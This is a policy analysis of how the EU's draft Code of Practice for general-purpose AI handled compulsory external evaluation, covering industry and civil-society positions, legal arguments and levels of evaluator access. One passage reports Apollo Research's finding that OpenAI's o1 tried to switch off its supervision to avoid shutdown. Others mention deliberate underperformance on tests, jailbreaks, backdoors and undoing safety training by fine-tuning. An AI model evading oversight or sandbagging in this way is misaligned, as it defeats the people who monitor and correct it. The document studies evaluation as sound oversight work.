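If the search failed, the provider could still release the model. As under the second draft, it had to explain in the Model Report why it had found nobody, but it now also had to take the missing assessment into account when deciding whether the risk was acceptable. For example, if a provider's own tests put a model just below the level of risk it had defined as unacceptable, it might have to add safeguards or delay the release, because the estimate was less certain without an outside check. This was an improvement on requiring only a written justification.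 But the drafters did not specify how much weight the missing assessment should carry, and the provider both set the risk limit and judged whether the model stayed under it.

### What became of the second draft's conditions

The third draft kept the added-risk condition as the exception for similarly safe models. The December draft already required the provider to prove that its model added no risk, so the change is smaller than it looks. The drafters replaced "sufficient evidence" with specific criteria and limited the choice of reference model.

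The third draft dropped the expertise condition, which had called for external assessment of risks that a provider could not properly assess itself. The drafters did not explain why in their summary of changes. Some of the idea remained in softer form. In text they were considering for a recital, they noted that external assessors could bring in expertise even when a model added no risk. Measure II.4.11 also required every evaluation team to combine technical skill with knowledge of the field it was testing. A company without a nuclear specialist would have had to bring one in if it needed to run new tests, but it could have hired that person as an employee.

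The March draft also applied the exceptions to the model as a whole, whereas in December a provider had applied the conditions to each risk separately. As a result, one new dangerous ability brought all of a model's identified risks back under external assessment.

### The same model under both drafts

The hypothetical model from December illustrates the difference. Only its hacking ability is new, but nobody at the company can judge the nuclear risk. In this example, the provider releases the model after 2 November 2025.

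| Risk | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|
| Large-scale manipulation | Internal assessment is enough | External assessment |
| Cyber offence | External assessment | External assessment |
| Nuclear weapons | External assessment because of missing expertise; if the search fails, internal assessment with a justification | External assessment because the model as a whole is not exempt; if the search fails, the provider must also weigh the missing assessment |

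Outsiders must now assess manipulation too, even if the company's social scientists ran an excellent study, because the model's hacking ability means that it is not similarly safe.

If the company removed the new hacking ability before release, the model would be no better than its predecessor at anything relevant, would have no new features and would meet all the other criteria. The second draft would still have required an external assessment of the nuclear risk, because the company could not judge that risk itself, but the third would have required no external assessment.

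### Did the requirement become wider or narrower?

Two early accounts of the change seem to contradict each other. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British data and AI research institute, welcomed changes that "make it harder for providers to self-exclude" from external assessment. LexisNexis wrote in the headline of its summary that the draft "narrows third-party evaluations".

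Marcus was right about new and more capable models. A provider could no longer decide for itself what evidence would satisfy the Code, compare its model with a rival's closed one, or submit only one of several risks to outside assessment. Companies usually release a flagship model because it can do more than the last one, so few flagships would have qualified for an exception.

LexisNexis was right about models that added no risk. A provider no longer needed outside help just because it did not understand a risk, and no provider needed outside help before November. The exception for safely derived models narrowed the requirement much less than its length suggests, because most such models would probably have counted as similar under the second draft.

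Of the two changes, the one Marcus described matters more for safety, because a new danger is more likely to appear in a model with new abilities than in a smaller copy of an old one. The loss of the expertise condition still matters, since a provider that cannot assess a risk may also be wrong to believe that its model adds none.

### First reactions

The trade association techUK (2025) published a neutral summary on the day the draft came out. In it, techUK told its members that companies releasing models with systemic risk would need independent external experts to evaluate those models.

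The law firm Slaughter and May reported that some other tech industry bodies, which it did not name, had said "serious issues remain" and had called the external risk assessments burdensome. It added that several large providers had said they would not sign the previous draft, and that early comments suggested the new one had not resolved all their concerns.

In her statement, Marcus responded to concerns about cost by citing an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which put the number of models covered by the rules on systemic risk at only around 25. She also cited the drafters' estimate that these rules would apply to 5 to 15 companies at any one time. Testing, monitoring and transparency, she wrote, cost a small fraction of the price of the computing power used to train such a model. Her reply is good on money but weaker on time, because 20 business days of testing could delay a launch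 by up to four weeks if the provider had not planned for them.

She was not satisfied with the draft as a whole. She thought the drafters had considerably diluted the safeguards since November by narrowing the range of risks and apparently weakening whistleblower protections. She thought that, for now, the Code would do more to help companies comply than to raise the standard of safety.

Anselm Küsters of the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, was harsher in *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*. He warned that under the influence of large American companies the Code might become a meaningless document that legitimised what they already did. He also thought the role of external evaluations remained unclear. This was too harsh about when a provider needed one, since the drafters had become much more specific on that point, but fairer about what should happen afterwards.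 A provider had to state in the Model Report whether and how assessors had informed its decision to release the model, and include their reports where confidentiality allowed. The drafters did not say what the provider should do if an assessor considered the model unsafe.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked the drafters to make external assessment optional. Its proposal would have revived both of the second draft's conditions in a much weaker form. The Code would have encouraged an external assessment only if the model added risk, the provider lacked the expertise, and a qualified assessor was available.

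## Early 2025: should external evaluation be compulsory?

Microsoft was behind the submission that asked the drafters to make external assessment optional. Its German subsidiary sent the paper to the economics ministry in Berlin on 8 April 2025, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Comments on the third draft had closed nine days earlier. Soder and Oueslati (2025) had argued the opposite on 20 March in *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better*, a position statement for the think tank interface. They wanted the Code to require an outside assessment by default, and to excuse a provider only if it had searched for four weeks without finding a qualified assessor. This was stricter than the third draft, which also exempted safely derived models and models as safe as an earlier one.

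Both sides assumed that providers would test their models. They disagreed about whether those tests were enough and whether the AI Act allowed the drafters to ask for more.

### The conflict of interest

Providers earn nothing from a new model until they release it, so a test result that shows the model is dangerous costs them money. Soder and Oueslati argued that this conflict of interest makes providers' own tests unreliable, like exams that students set and mark themselves.

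They thought the problem was worse for AI than for most products because the tester has so much freedom. Someone who measures a model's hacking ability chooses the tasks, the tools the model may use, the number of attempts and the score that counts as worrying. A team under pressure to launch can weaken the test slightly with each choice without falsifying anything, and perhaps without noticing.

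They cited the corporate scandals at Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence. The first two are weak support for the argument, because Enron, an American energy company, and Wirecard, a German payments company, both had outside auditors who approved their accounts for years. These cases show that profit can make a company dishonest, but also that an outside check can fail, especially if the company pays for it. Boeing is a better example, because the American aviation regulator had left much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees before two of the aircraft crashed.

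An external evaluator may also have a conflict of interest, because it wants the provider to hire it again or at least give it access to the next model. In March, the drafters tried to address this by ruling out financial, operational and management dependence on the provider. A weaker rule would have undermined the argument for outside testing, since a dependent evaluator has much the same incentives as an employee.

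In its paper on the third draft, Microsoft argued that the science of evaluating AI was young and that nobody yet had well-founded criteria for judging whether an external test was valid, so a compulsory test would use up scarce safety staff without clearly making anyone safer. It did not address the conflict of interest. Its argument is a fair warning against expecting too much of external evaluators, but it applies just as much to the provider's own tests. Without agreed criteria, the people who design a test have more discretion, so it matters more whether they have an interest in the result.

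A less demanding remedy would be to let outsiders review the provider's tests without running their own. But a reviewer who objected to weak tools or too few attempts could only suspect that a better test would have found something.

### Outside checks elsewhere in EU law

Soder and Oueslati also wrote that the EU requires external assessment in all safety-critical industries. They asked how the most powerful AI models could be exempt when syringes and boilers are not. They considered the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, a particularly close parallel because it required yearly external assessments of very large platforms, even though the technology was sensitive and few organisations had experience of such assessments.

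The claim about all safety-critical industries is too broad. Under EU law on medical devices, manufacturers certify most products in the lowest risk class themselves. For a plain sterile syringe without a needle, an outside body checks only that the manufacturer keeps it sterile and that its measurement markings are accurate. Manufacturers also certify most machines themselves. Under the machinery rules in force in early 2025, even the maker of a dangerous machine such as a circular saw could often do so if it followed the harmonised standards.

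The AI Act itself is an awkward precedent for compulsory external evaluation. For most of the uses it lists as high-risk, such as software that sorts job applications or marks exams, the provider checks its own system without an outside body. A provider could reasonably ask why the same law should require outside evaluators for general-purpose models when the relevant article does not mention such evaluators. One answer is that a failure of such a model could harm far more people. Another is that the duties for high-risk systems are easier to write as a checklist.

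The regimes also differ in what the outsiders examine and what they compare it with.

| Regime | What outsiders examine | What they compare it with | Can they stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices in the higher risk classes | Technical documents, clinical evidence, quality management | Safety requirements in the law, often with detailed technical standards | Yes |
| Pressure equipment in the higher risk categories | Design, production and often the finished product | Safety requirements in the law, often with numerical limits | Yes |
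| Very large online platforms | Whether the platform met its legal duties over the past year | Those duties, and any codes of conduct the platform has joined | No |
| Models with systemic risk under the third draft | The model's risks, including by testing it | The provider's own criteria for acceptable risk | No |

No numerical limit exists for how much help a model may give somebody planning a cyberattack, and two competent evaluators could use different tasks and disagree about the result. By contrast, the EU's rules on pressure equipment normally require a vessel such as a boiler to withstand a test at no less than 1.43 times its maximum allowable pressure. A boiler rated for 10 bar has to hold at 14.3 bar, and two competent inspectors will nearly always agree on whether it passed.

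The comparison with platforms avoids this problem because the Digital Services Act also lacks precise pass marks for systemic risk. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. If the auditor's opinion is not fully positive, the platform has a month to say how it will follow the recommendations or why it won't. The Code similarly lets a provider disagree with an assessor in writing.

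But the auditors examine a service that is already running. They may test its algorithms to check whether the platform has met its duties, including the duty to assess its own risks. This is closer to auditing an AI developer's procedures than to externally evaluating its model. The platform law is therefore a precedent for requiring outside scrutiny before a profession of auditors exists, but not for requiring it before release or including new tests of dangerous capabilities. The laws on devices and boilers do provide for checks before sale, but they rely on standards of a kind that did not exist for AI.

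### Companies that build on the models

Thousands of companies build products on general-purpose models that they can't examine properly. Soder and Oueslati contrasted these companies with car manufacturers, which are usually powerful enough to demand extensive certificates from their suppliers. A start-up that builds on a large technology company's model has to accept that company's terms. If the model proves unsafe, the start-up may face legal claims and lose its reputation.

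Their argument is partly about cost. If a large provider doesn't pay for an outside assessment, many smaller companies have to check the same model separately. If 5,000 companies each spent €10,000 on basic safety tests, they would spend €50 million in total, without the access to the model that a good external evaluator gets.

*Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper on the second draft, presented the interests of downstream firms quite differently. Google's German subsidiary filed the paper, according to the Bundestag Lobbyregister's *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2025). In it, Google warned of an unnecessary burden on industries that adapt models, or that already have their own safety approvals, such as car manufacturing, chemicals and banking.

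This fear was exaggerated with regard to external evaluation, since a bank that only uses a model is not its provider. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* added in its opening pages that a company that modifies a model should have duties only for its modification.

A more serious weakness of the downstream argument is that the assessments did not cover the risks most customers worry about. The third draft required assessment of four risks: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human oversight. A hospital that wants software to summarise patient records mainly needs to know how often the model leaves out an allergy, which it would not learn from a test of whether the model can help build a nerve agent.

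Customers might not have seen the results either, because the assessors' reports went to the AI Office as part of the Model Report. In *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, a joint paper marked confidential, several unnamed model providers had asked that outside assessors not be allowed to publish any of their findings, because publication might discourage cooperation. Under that rule, a downstream company would have known at most that somebody had tested the model. This may be worth something, since a provider that expects an outside test has a reason to be careful, but it is much less than the independent and credible information that Soder and Oueslati hoped for.

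### The legal argument from Recital 114

Microsoft objected mainly on legal grounds. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* argued that the AI Act requires providers to evaluate their models but does not prescribe a method, and that Recital 114 explicitly lets them choose between internal and external testing. On this reading, the drafters could encourage outside assessment but not require it. The joint paper by model providers made the same point about the second draft, and listed compulsory third-party assessment among the provisions that went beyond the Act.

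The reply starts from the words "as appropriate" in the recital. An appropriate measure can also be required. Suppose a law requires employers to protect workers "with helmets or other equipment, as appropriate". An employer may choose sunglasses for a lifeguard, but only a helmet is appropriate on a building site with falling bricks. A safety guide for builders that requires helmets is consistent with the law because it explains what the law means for a particular kind of work.

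The Code is supposed to be this kind of guide. Under Article 56 of the Act, a code should cover the measures and procedures for assessing and managing systemic risks, and these should be proportionate to the risks. If the drafters could only repeat the choices in the Act, the Code would give providers no more guidance than the law itself. A provider that considers internal testing appropriate can also decline to sign the Code.

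This reply shows that the drafters could require outside testing in some cases, but not that such testing is appropriate for nearly every new model. In the helmet example, everybody can see the bricks, whereas people disagree about whether a new AI model needs an outside evaluator. The drafters had to answer that question with reasons about risk rather than the recital's wording.

The third draft of the Code states in its opening pages that a measure must be suitable for its purpose, necessary to achieve it and not excessively burdensome. It also aims to recognise less burdensome methods that a provider can show to be at least as safe. By this test, external evaluation is probably suitable, since it adds people with different knowledge and incentives. Necessity is harder to establish, because a provider could propose an outside review of its internal tests as a milder alternative. Whether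 external evaluation is necessary then depends on how much such a review would miss.

In February, Microsoft had taken a stricter view of recitals. In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, which it sent to the same ministry, it asked the drafters to remove copyright rules that treated recitals like the enforceable obligations in the Act's articles. In April it relied on a recital to show what the Act permits. The two positions are compatible, because one can use a recital to interpret a law without drawing new duties from it. But if recitals have so little force, Recital 114 cannot guarantee providers a free choice either, and Article 55 doesn't say who should test.

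Microsoft and the joint paper would both have kept external assessment in the Code, but encouraged it only where both of the second draft's conditions were met. The joint paper suggested that the added risk should also be "substantial".

Requiring both conditions would have changed the outcome for the invented model from the second draft. Its hacking ability was new, but the company employed forty security engineers, so the expertise condition was not met. Nobody at the company could judge the nuclear risk, but the model did not add to that risk, so the other condition was not met. Neither condition was met for manipulation. The Code would not even have encouraged an outside assessment of any of the three risks, because it would have done so only when a model posed a new danger and the company admitted that it lacked the expertise to assess it.

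### Pre-approval and delay

Supporters of external evaluation cited medical devices and boilers, which made the providers' fear of a "de facto pre-approval regime" more plausible because both are subject to pre-approval. A manufacturer of heart valves, for example, may not sell them in the EU until an outside body has issued a certificate.

The drafters' answer, in December and again in March, was to require external evaluation but not the evaluator's approval. Providers would still have felt some pressure to follow the evaluator's conclusions. Suppose an evaluator concludes that a model can help amateurs make a toxin, and the provider releases it anyway. If someone later uses the model for an attack, the AI Office, the press and perhaps a court will read that conclusion, so most companies would hesitate to launch. But this pressure comes from the finding, and it would be odd to call it a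 defect of external evaluation. It becomes a problem if the evaluator is wrong, which is one reason why the provider's right to disagree in writing is important. The joint paper proposed dropping the duty to report disagreements, although this duty gives a provider the chance to put its side on record.

Google wrote that compulsory third-party assessments contradicted the Act's risk-based approach, might expose intellectual property and would create "bottlenecks". The first objection was weak even against the second draft, which required an assessment only in cases of added risk or missing expertise. Google also wrote that "independent testing should be preferred", but didn't explain how this differed from what it was criticising.

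The concern about a bottleneck was reasonable. The drafters suggested 20 business days for most tests, so a provider that released three major models a year and waited for each test to finish would wait 60 business days, nearly a quarter of a working year. It could avoid most of this delay by letting outsiders test at the same time as its own staff, but the outsiders would then often have an unfinished version, which would make their results less accurate.

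The exceptions in the third draft reduced the delay for small updates, and an early start would have reduced it for large ones. Soder and Oueslati wanted to limit the search for an assessor to four weeks, which would have kept a shortage of evaluators from holding up a release indefinitely. Some delay would have remained. A company in close competition may consider even two weeks damaging, and supporters of compulsory testing had to argue that the safety benefit was worth the delay.

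### Did outsiders find what internal teams missed?

This benefit depends on whether outsiders discover things that a company's own staff would not. In March 2025, Shayne Longpre and colleagues published *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a position paper by specialists in computer security, machine learning, law and other fields. It does not report an experiment comparing internal and external teams. It recommends standard reports for flaws in AI systems, programmes in which providers accept these reports and protect the people who make them, and a shared way to pass the reports on to everyone affected. These proposals mainly help people who find a problem in a model after its release, so they give some support to outside scrutiny in general but little to a compulsory test before launch.

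Apollo Research's work on OpenAI's o1 model in December 2024 provided more direct evidence. Apollo gave the model a goal, told it to pursue that goal strongly, and let it find information suggesting that it was under supervision and would be shut down if it pursued the goal. In about 5% of runs, o1 tried to switch off the supervision. OpenAI published the result in its report on the model. Apollo specialised in deception by AI systems, the kind of expertise a provider might lack.

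However, the result doesn't show that OpenAI's staff would have missed the behaviour. They might have found it with a similar test, or decided that such an artificial situation revealed little about normal use. The 5% also depends heavily on Apollo's instructions. A fair comparison would give an internal and an external team the same model, time and tools, and then count the serious problems that only one of them found. Apollo made no such comparison, so its test shows that outsiders can add useful findings, but not how often they do.

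Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* gives a reason to expect that they often will. The non-profit, whose founders include Google and Microsoft, welcomed the requirement for external evaluation of some models because no evaluation works without a broad range of expertise. Even a perfectly honest provider may employ excellent programmers but know little about viruses, election campaigns or power grids. It could also hire experts in these fields, so the argument is strongest where the knowledge is secret or very rare.

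News about OpenAI in April 2025 strengthened the argument that providers might not test thoroughly if left to themselves. Eight people familiar with the matter had told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups recently had only days to evaluate OpenAI's models, according to Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) reported that the company used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* contrasted six months for GPT-4 in 2023 with sometimes less than a week for newer models, a reduction that one current tester called reckless.

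A short deadline can cause evaluators to miss an ability. Suppose a model succeeds at a task 1% of the time, and a team needs the 20 business days that the third draft suggested to make 300 attempts. The team would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. In three days it could make only 45 attempts, and that chance would fall to about 36%, so the team might report in good faith that the model could not do the task.

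The news reports are limited evidence. They depend on anonymous sources at or near one company. GPT-4 was a major step forward, so it may have needed more testing than later models that resembled it. Automated tests can also do in a day what once took weeks. The reports contain no example of a danger that OpenAI missed because of the shorter deadlines.

They support a more limited conclusion, that a provider could sharply shorten its tests when competition increased. Outside groups had also lost time, so requiring providers to involve them would not have solved the problem by itself, since an outside evaluator with three days is hardly better off than an employee with the same deadline. For preventing rushed tests, the suggested 20 business days were as important as the rule that testers had to come from outside.

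### Open letters and lobbying

Civil society groups started writing to the Commission soon after the third draft appeared, mostly about fundamental rights. 5Rights Foundation's *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025) was a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. Its signatories objected that the drafters had made the assessment of risks to fundamental rights and children voluntary. They also noted that external assessors had to examine only the risks a provider had identified. This gap would remain even if external testing were compulsory, because no outsider would have to check a provider's decision that its model poses no systemic risk of, for example, abusive images.

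*The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, from the video-focused human rights organisation WITNESS, recalls another joint objection from March 2025, in which WITNESS and other groups complained of a "retreat from default third-party evaluation". This is hard to reconcile with the third draft, which made external assessment the default when the second had not. The complaint makes more sense in comparison with the first draft, which exempted no model from testing before release.

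The letter that dealt most directly with outside testing came on 25 June. More than 40 signatories wrote to Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the Commission, according to CADE Project's *European Commission faces pressure as deadline nears for AI Code of Practice*. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Daron Acemoglu, who had won Nobel Prizes in physics and economics the year before, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an American non-profit. They made three requests:

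- compulsory third-party testing of models with systemic risk
- regular updates of the Code, with an emergency procedure for imminent large-scale threats
- 100 staff for the AI Office's safety unit and 200 for the AI Office as a whole

The signatories argued that independent assessment would show whether safeguards worked and would counter the commercial pressure to release models quickly. CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* quotes their warning that major providers had "drastically scaled back transparency and the rigour of safety-testing". This claim was broader than the April reports could support, since those reports concerned only OpenAI. The signatories also wrote that most of the duties would affect few companies and overlapped with what the industry already did.

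The letter's signatories mainly asked the Commission to preserve and strengthen a provision already in the March draft. CADE Project's summary describes this request as "testing" and "audits" and mentions no exceptions. A provider could satisfy a demand for an audit with a review of its paperwork, so the difference between testing and audits would have mattered to anyone turning the letter into a rule. The names on the letter gave it weight in the press, and Hinton and Russell know a great deal about AI risk, but whether the AI Act permits compulsory external evaluation is a question for lawyers.

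Catelijne Muller, president of the Dutch organisation ALLAI, co-signed what was apparently the same letter. In ALLAI's *Open Letter*, she rejected the argument that regulation stifles innovation and said that a true innovator designs a car with brakes. This is a good answer to people who want no safety rules, but it doesn't settle the dispute about external evaluation, because both sides wanted safety measures and disagreed about who should test them.

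Opponents also acted together. In a joint industry statement in May 2025, EuroISPA (2025), an association of European internet providers, and other groups objected to "mandatory involvement of third parties in risk assessments". They asked for a much simpler and less prescriptive text and warned that the Code might otherwise deter companies from taking part. Kroet (2025) reported in the Euronews article *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that the American government had also written to the Commission to push back against the Code.

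Kroet's article mainly covered an investigation by two campaign groups that monitor lobbying. Their report, Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, described how model providers attended dedicated workshops with the chairs, while civil society got only one workshop, after the third draft. The groups also found that Google and Microsoft had used identical wording to ask that illegal discrimination become an optional risk, which it did in March.

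External evaluation is a poor example of the industry influence the investigators described, because providers had asked for optional assessment after the second draft and the third made it the default. A non-profit worker told the investigators that the industry had resisted external evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to" its resistance on copyright. Still, the companies could refuse to sign. Meta's chief lobbyist had said that it would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its participation. One civil society representative said the Code would be "a joke" without the providers' signatures, and expected the Commission to concede enough to get them.

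## Early 2025: confidentiality, security and the supply of evaluators

Microsoft also had practical objections to compulsory external evaluation. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, it asked the drafters to drop their emphasis on deep access to models and warned that there were few expert outside assessors. A provider could admit that its own tests involved a conflict of interest and still worry about giving outsiders access to its most valuable product, or about finding outsiders qualified to test it.

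### Levels of access

Evaluators classify access by how much of a model's inner workings they can see. With black-box access, they can only send inputs and read outputs. With grey-box access, they can also see or change some of what happens in between. With white-box access, they can examine and alter everything, including the weights. Papers define these categories differently. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) treated fine-tuning as a white-box technique, while *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) mostly counted it as grey-box. A contract that promises "grey-box access" is therefore ambiguous unless it lists what the evaluator may do.

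An evaluator can use ordinary queries to see what a customer could get from the model. The provider risks little, since it is about to sell the same access to the public. But a model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so an evaluator can find failures this way but cannot prove that there are none.

A helpful-only version lets the evaluator measure what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. If the evaluator can also switch the provider's input and output filters on and off, they can measure how much protection each filter adds. Charnock and colleagues still call this black-box access, because the evaluator sees only inputs and outputs. But it is riskier for the provider, because a malicious evaluator, or someone who had stolen an evaluator's password, would have a model that wouldn't refuse to help with a cyberattack.

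Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and providers often hide the full text from customers. An evaluator who can read it is better able to tell whether a model that failed a virology test lacked the knowledge, refused to answer, or deliberately underperformed. The written reasoning may be misleading, though. Casper and colleagues noted that language models' explanations of their decisions tend not to match how the models actually reached them. The provider's main risk is that a competitor obtains the text and trains its own model on it.

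Token probabilities help evaluators find rare behaviour. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one. If, at some point in a test, the model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of picking the token that starts a forbidden command, an evaluator who sees only the chosen tokens needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing this at least once. An evaluator who sees the probabilities can find the 1 in 10,000 figure in a single attempt. For a longer answer, the evaluator can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the result applies only to that exact wording.

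The same numbers can reveal details of a model's design. A model produces its scores for all tokens by multiplying an internal list of numbers by a fixed matrix. If the list has *h* entries, the scores can vary in at most *h* independent directions. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can therefore work out *h*, which is a clue to the model's size. Charnock and colleagues cite an attack of this kind as a reason for caution.

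Fine-tuning lets an evaluator test how easily a model's safety training can be undone. In experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, researchers undid it almost entirely with a small number of harmful examples. Such tests matter most if customers will be able to fine-tune the model or download its weights. For a closed model that nobody outside can modify, they mainly show what someone who stole the weights could do. The risk to the provider is that the training examples that worked could leak and others could reuse them.

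With white-box access, evaluators can study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, and its gradients, which show how small changes would affect the output. They can then calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a prompt are most likely to get past a refusal. Casper and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the evaluator can only compare answers, but white-box access lets them try to train a classifier to tell from the activations whether the user claimed to be conservative or liberal. If they can't, that is strong evidence that the model doesn't retain the information it would need to pander, though a better classifier might still succeed. White-box access also carries the greatest risk for the provider, because anyone who can copy the weights can run the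 model themselves.

An evaluator can also ask for documents, such as descriptions of the training data, the code and the results of internal tests. Casper and colleagues call this "outside-the-box" access. Evaluators can use it to decide where to look and to avoid repeating tests that the provider has already run well. But a page about how a company selects its training data may be more useful to a competitor than the results of weeks of queries.

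### How much access does a test need?

Casper and colleagues argued in detail for deeper access, saying that black-box methods are unreliable for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden triggers that change its behaviour). They also noted that researchers found some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by using white-box methods on an open model and then trying the results on the closed ones. This shows that white-box methods are powerful, but also that outsiders can benefit from them without seeing inside the closed model. Three of the paper's authors worked at Apollo Research, which tests models for a living and would gain from better access, though this doesn't make the technical argument wrong.

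*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit. Such access carries fewer risks than deeper access, and its results show how the system would behave in practice. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more. Its position is compatible with the view that a dangerous model may require deeper access, since it treats black-box access only as a minimum.

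*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, March 2025) argues that a model can behave differently depending on where and how people use it, so a test in one setting may miss an ability that would be visible in the model's activations. The paper also makes a weaker argument, comparing most black-box testing to asking a machine whether it is safe. This is unfair to the better tests, which observe what a model does, such as whether it reaches a protected file in a simulated company network.

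How often this happens in the most capable closed models is unclear. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that white-box access had proved most useful on open-source models, and that external evaluators had not yet piloted it on closed ones. They relied on public information, so they may have missed a confidential trial. Casper and Tlaie co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm their earlier work.

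Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, depending on the release:

- black-box access with basic information for a minor update or a model with low systemic risk
- fine-tuning, token probabilities and fuller information for a model with clearly greater capabilities
- white-box access with comprehensive information for the largest jumps in capability, when the decision to release depends on the evaluation

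They consider the middle level "clearly within reach" for the leading companies. It includes the helpful-only versions and hidden reasoning that they already put in the lowest level, but not activations or gradients. This is a sensible compromise for most of the disputes over the Code, because it lets evaluators answer many questions that they cannot answer with ordinary queries, while the weights stay with the provider.

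The drafters had been more ambitious in December. Measure 10.9 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* committed signatories to working towards grey- and white-box access for more internal and external evaluators, after weighing the benefits against the security risks. Microsoft's paper on the third draft suggested more flexible ways to involve outsiders, such as letting them contribute to tests that the provider runs itself and rewarding people who report flaws. The first protects the model well, because outsiders supply questions without getting access to it. But the provider then decides how thoroughly to test the model and which results to pass on, which brings back much of the conflict of interest. Rewarding people for reporting individual flaws doesn't show how capable a model is.

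### Trade secrets

Evaluators can leak a company's secrets without intending to. Someone who tests models for several providers may learn at one company that a certain training method works well, and then ask a question at another that reveals this. Charnock and colleagues list this among the risks of deeper access. Casper and colleagues had already argued that employees may be a greater danger, because AI companies regularly try to recruit each other's researchers.

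The usual remedy is a contract. Financial auditors see their clients' most sensitive figures under non-disclosure clauses, receive training in handling confidential material, and agree in advance on what they will examine. Microsoft itself wrote in *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* that the evolving norm in AI was to give selected assessors access under strict guidelines, with security and confidentiality restrictions. It was objecting to "non-restrictive" access, mainly after release, but its description shows that companies already had a way to share models with people they trusted.

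A contract can't undo a leak, and a non-profit with twenty employees could never pay for the damage from leaking a secret worth a billion euros. It is therefore safer to limit what evaluators see. Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, logs of who opened which file, and access only to what each person needs. An expert testing a model's hacking ability, for example, rarely needs to know the exact mix of its training data.

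Tlaie and Farrell add that legal safeguards should not weaken whistleblower protection. An evaluator who discovers that a provider has hidden a dangerous result from the AI Office needs to be able to report it, even if the contract requires confidentiality.

### Theft of the weights

A provider can cancel a stolen password for a query service but cannot recall copied weights. Commitment 12 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* therefore called on signatories to protect unreleased weights against well-resourced criminal groups and other non-state attackers, including insiders. This was in some tension with Measure 10.9 of the same draft, because every additional person with white-box access is a potential insider.

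Tlaie and Farrell sorted the threats to remote evaluation by how much skill and money an attacker needs and how deliberate the attack is. The threats range from somebody accidentally posting an access key online to a government breaking into the evaluator's systems, or working out details of a model from the power consumption and timing of the hardware it runs on. None of these requires a malicious evaluator, and a small organisation may be easier to attack than the provider.

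One solution is to let evaluators run white-box methods through an interface while the weights stay on the provider's servers, which Casper and colleagues call "de facto white-box" access. In one version, evaluators develop their tests on a mock model that they can take apart freely, then send the tests to the provider to run on the real model. Designing a safe interface is difficult because seemingly harmless data can be revealing. A small share of the weights may be useless to a thief, but the product of weights and activations might let someone reconstruct the parameters. Casper and colleagues therefore suggested letting a provider object to a particular request and having someone else decide.

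Another solution is a secure room at the provider's offices. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024) lists this as a way to give evaluators unrestricted white-box access with less risk of leaks. The best-known precedent is nuclear inspection, in which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit facilities in person. The agency employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries, according to Casper and colleagues.

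Tlaie and Farrell also preferred on-site testing but called it "currently unfeasible", because AI has no such agency and governments might see foreign inspectors as intruders or spies. This is too pessimistic for the Code, because their reasons apply to inspections that an outside authority imposes. Under the Code, a provider would choose its own evaluator and could invite the team to California for a month. Tlaie and Farrell recognised this when they recommended voluntary visits in the meantime.

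Secured hardware could make travel unnecessary. A trusted execution environment is a sealed area of a computer that even the machine's operator can't look into. A provider could load its model's weights there and an evaluator could load secret test questions, and neither would see the other's data. This would protect evaluators too, since a provider that knows the questions can train its next model to pass. Tlaie and Farrell thought this the most promising technical solution but did not know whether it could handle models with billions of parameters. They also considered homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted data without decrypting it, but thought it far from ready for modern language models.

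### Dangerous knowledge and classified information

A good test of whether a model can help build a weapon may produce instructions for building one. The evaluator's files might name specific pathogens or describe how to bypass a safeguard. The remedies are to remove such details from reports, store the full records in few places, and share them only with evaluators whose security is good enough. Charnock and colleagues also mention screening staff and escorting visitors, which other industries do routinely. The provider's own tests create the same kind of records, so the added risk comes from having one more copy. That risk may be very small for a report on manipulation but could be large for one on nerve agents.

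Classified information poses the opposite problem, because the government is keeping secrets from the provider. Contracts and secured hardware can't help a provider that isn't allowed to know which details of a nuclear weapon are secret, but a government evaluator with cleared staff can.

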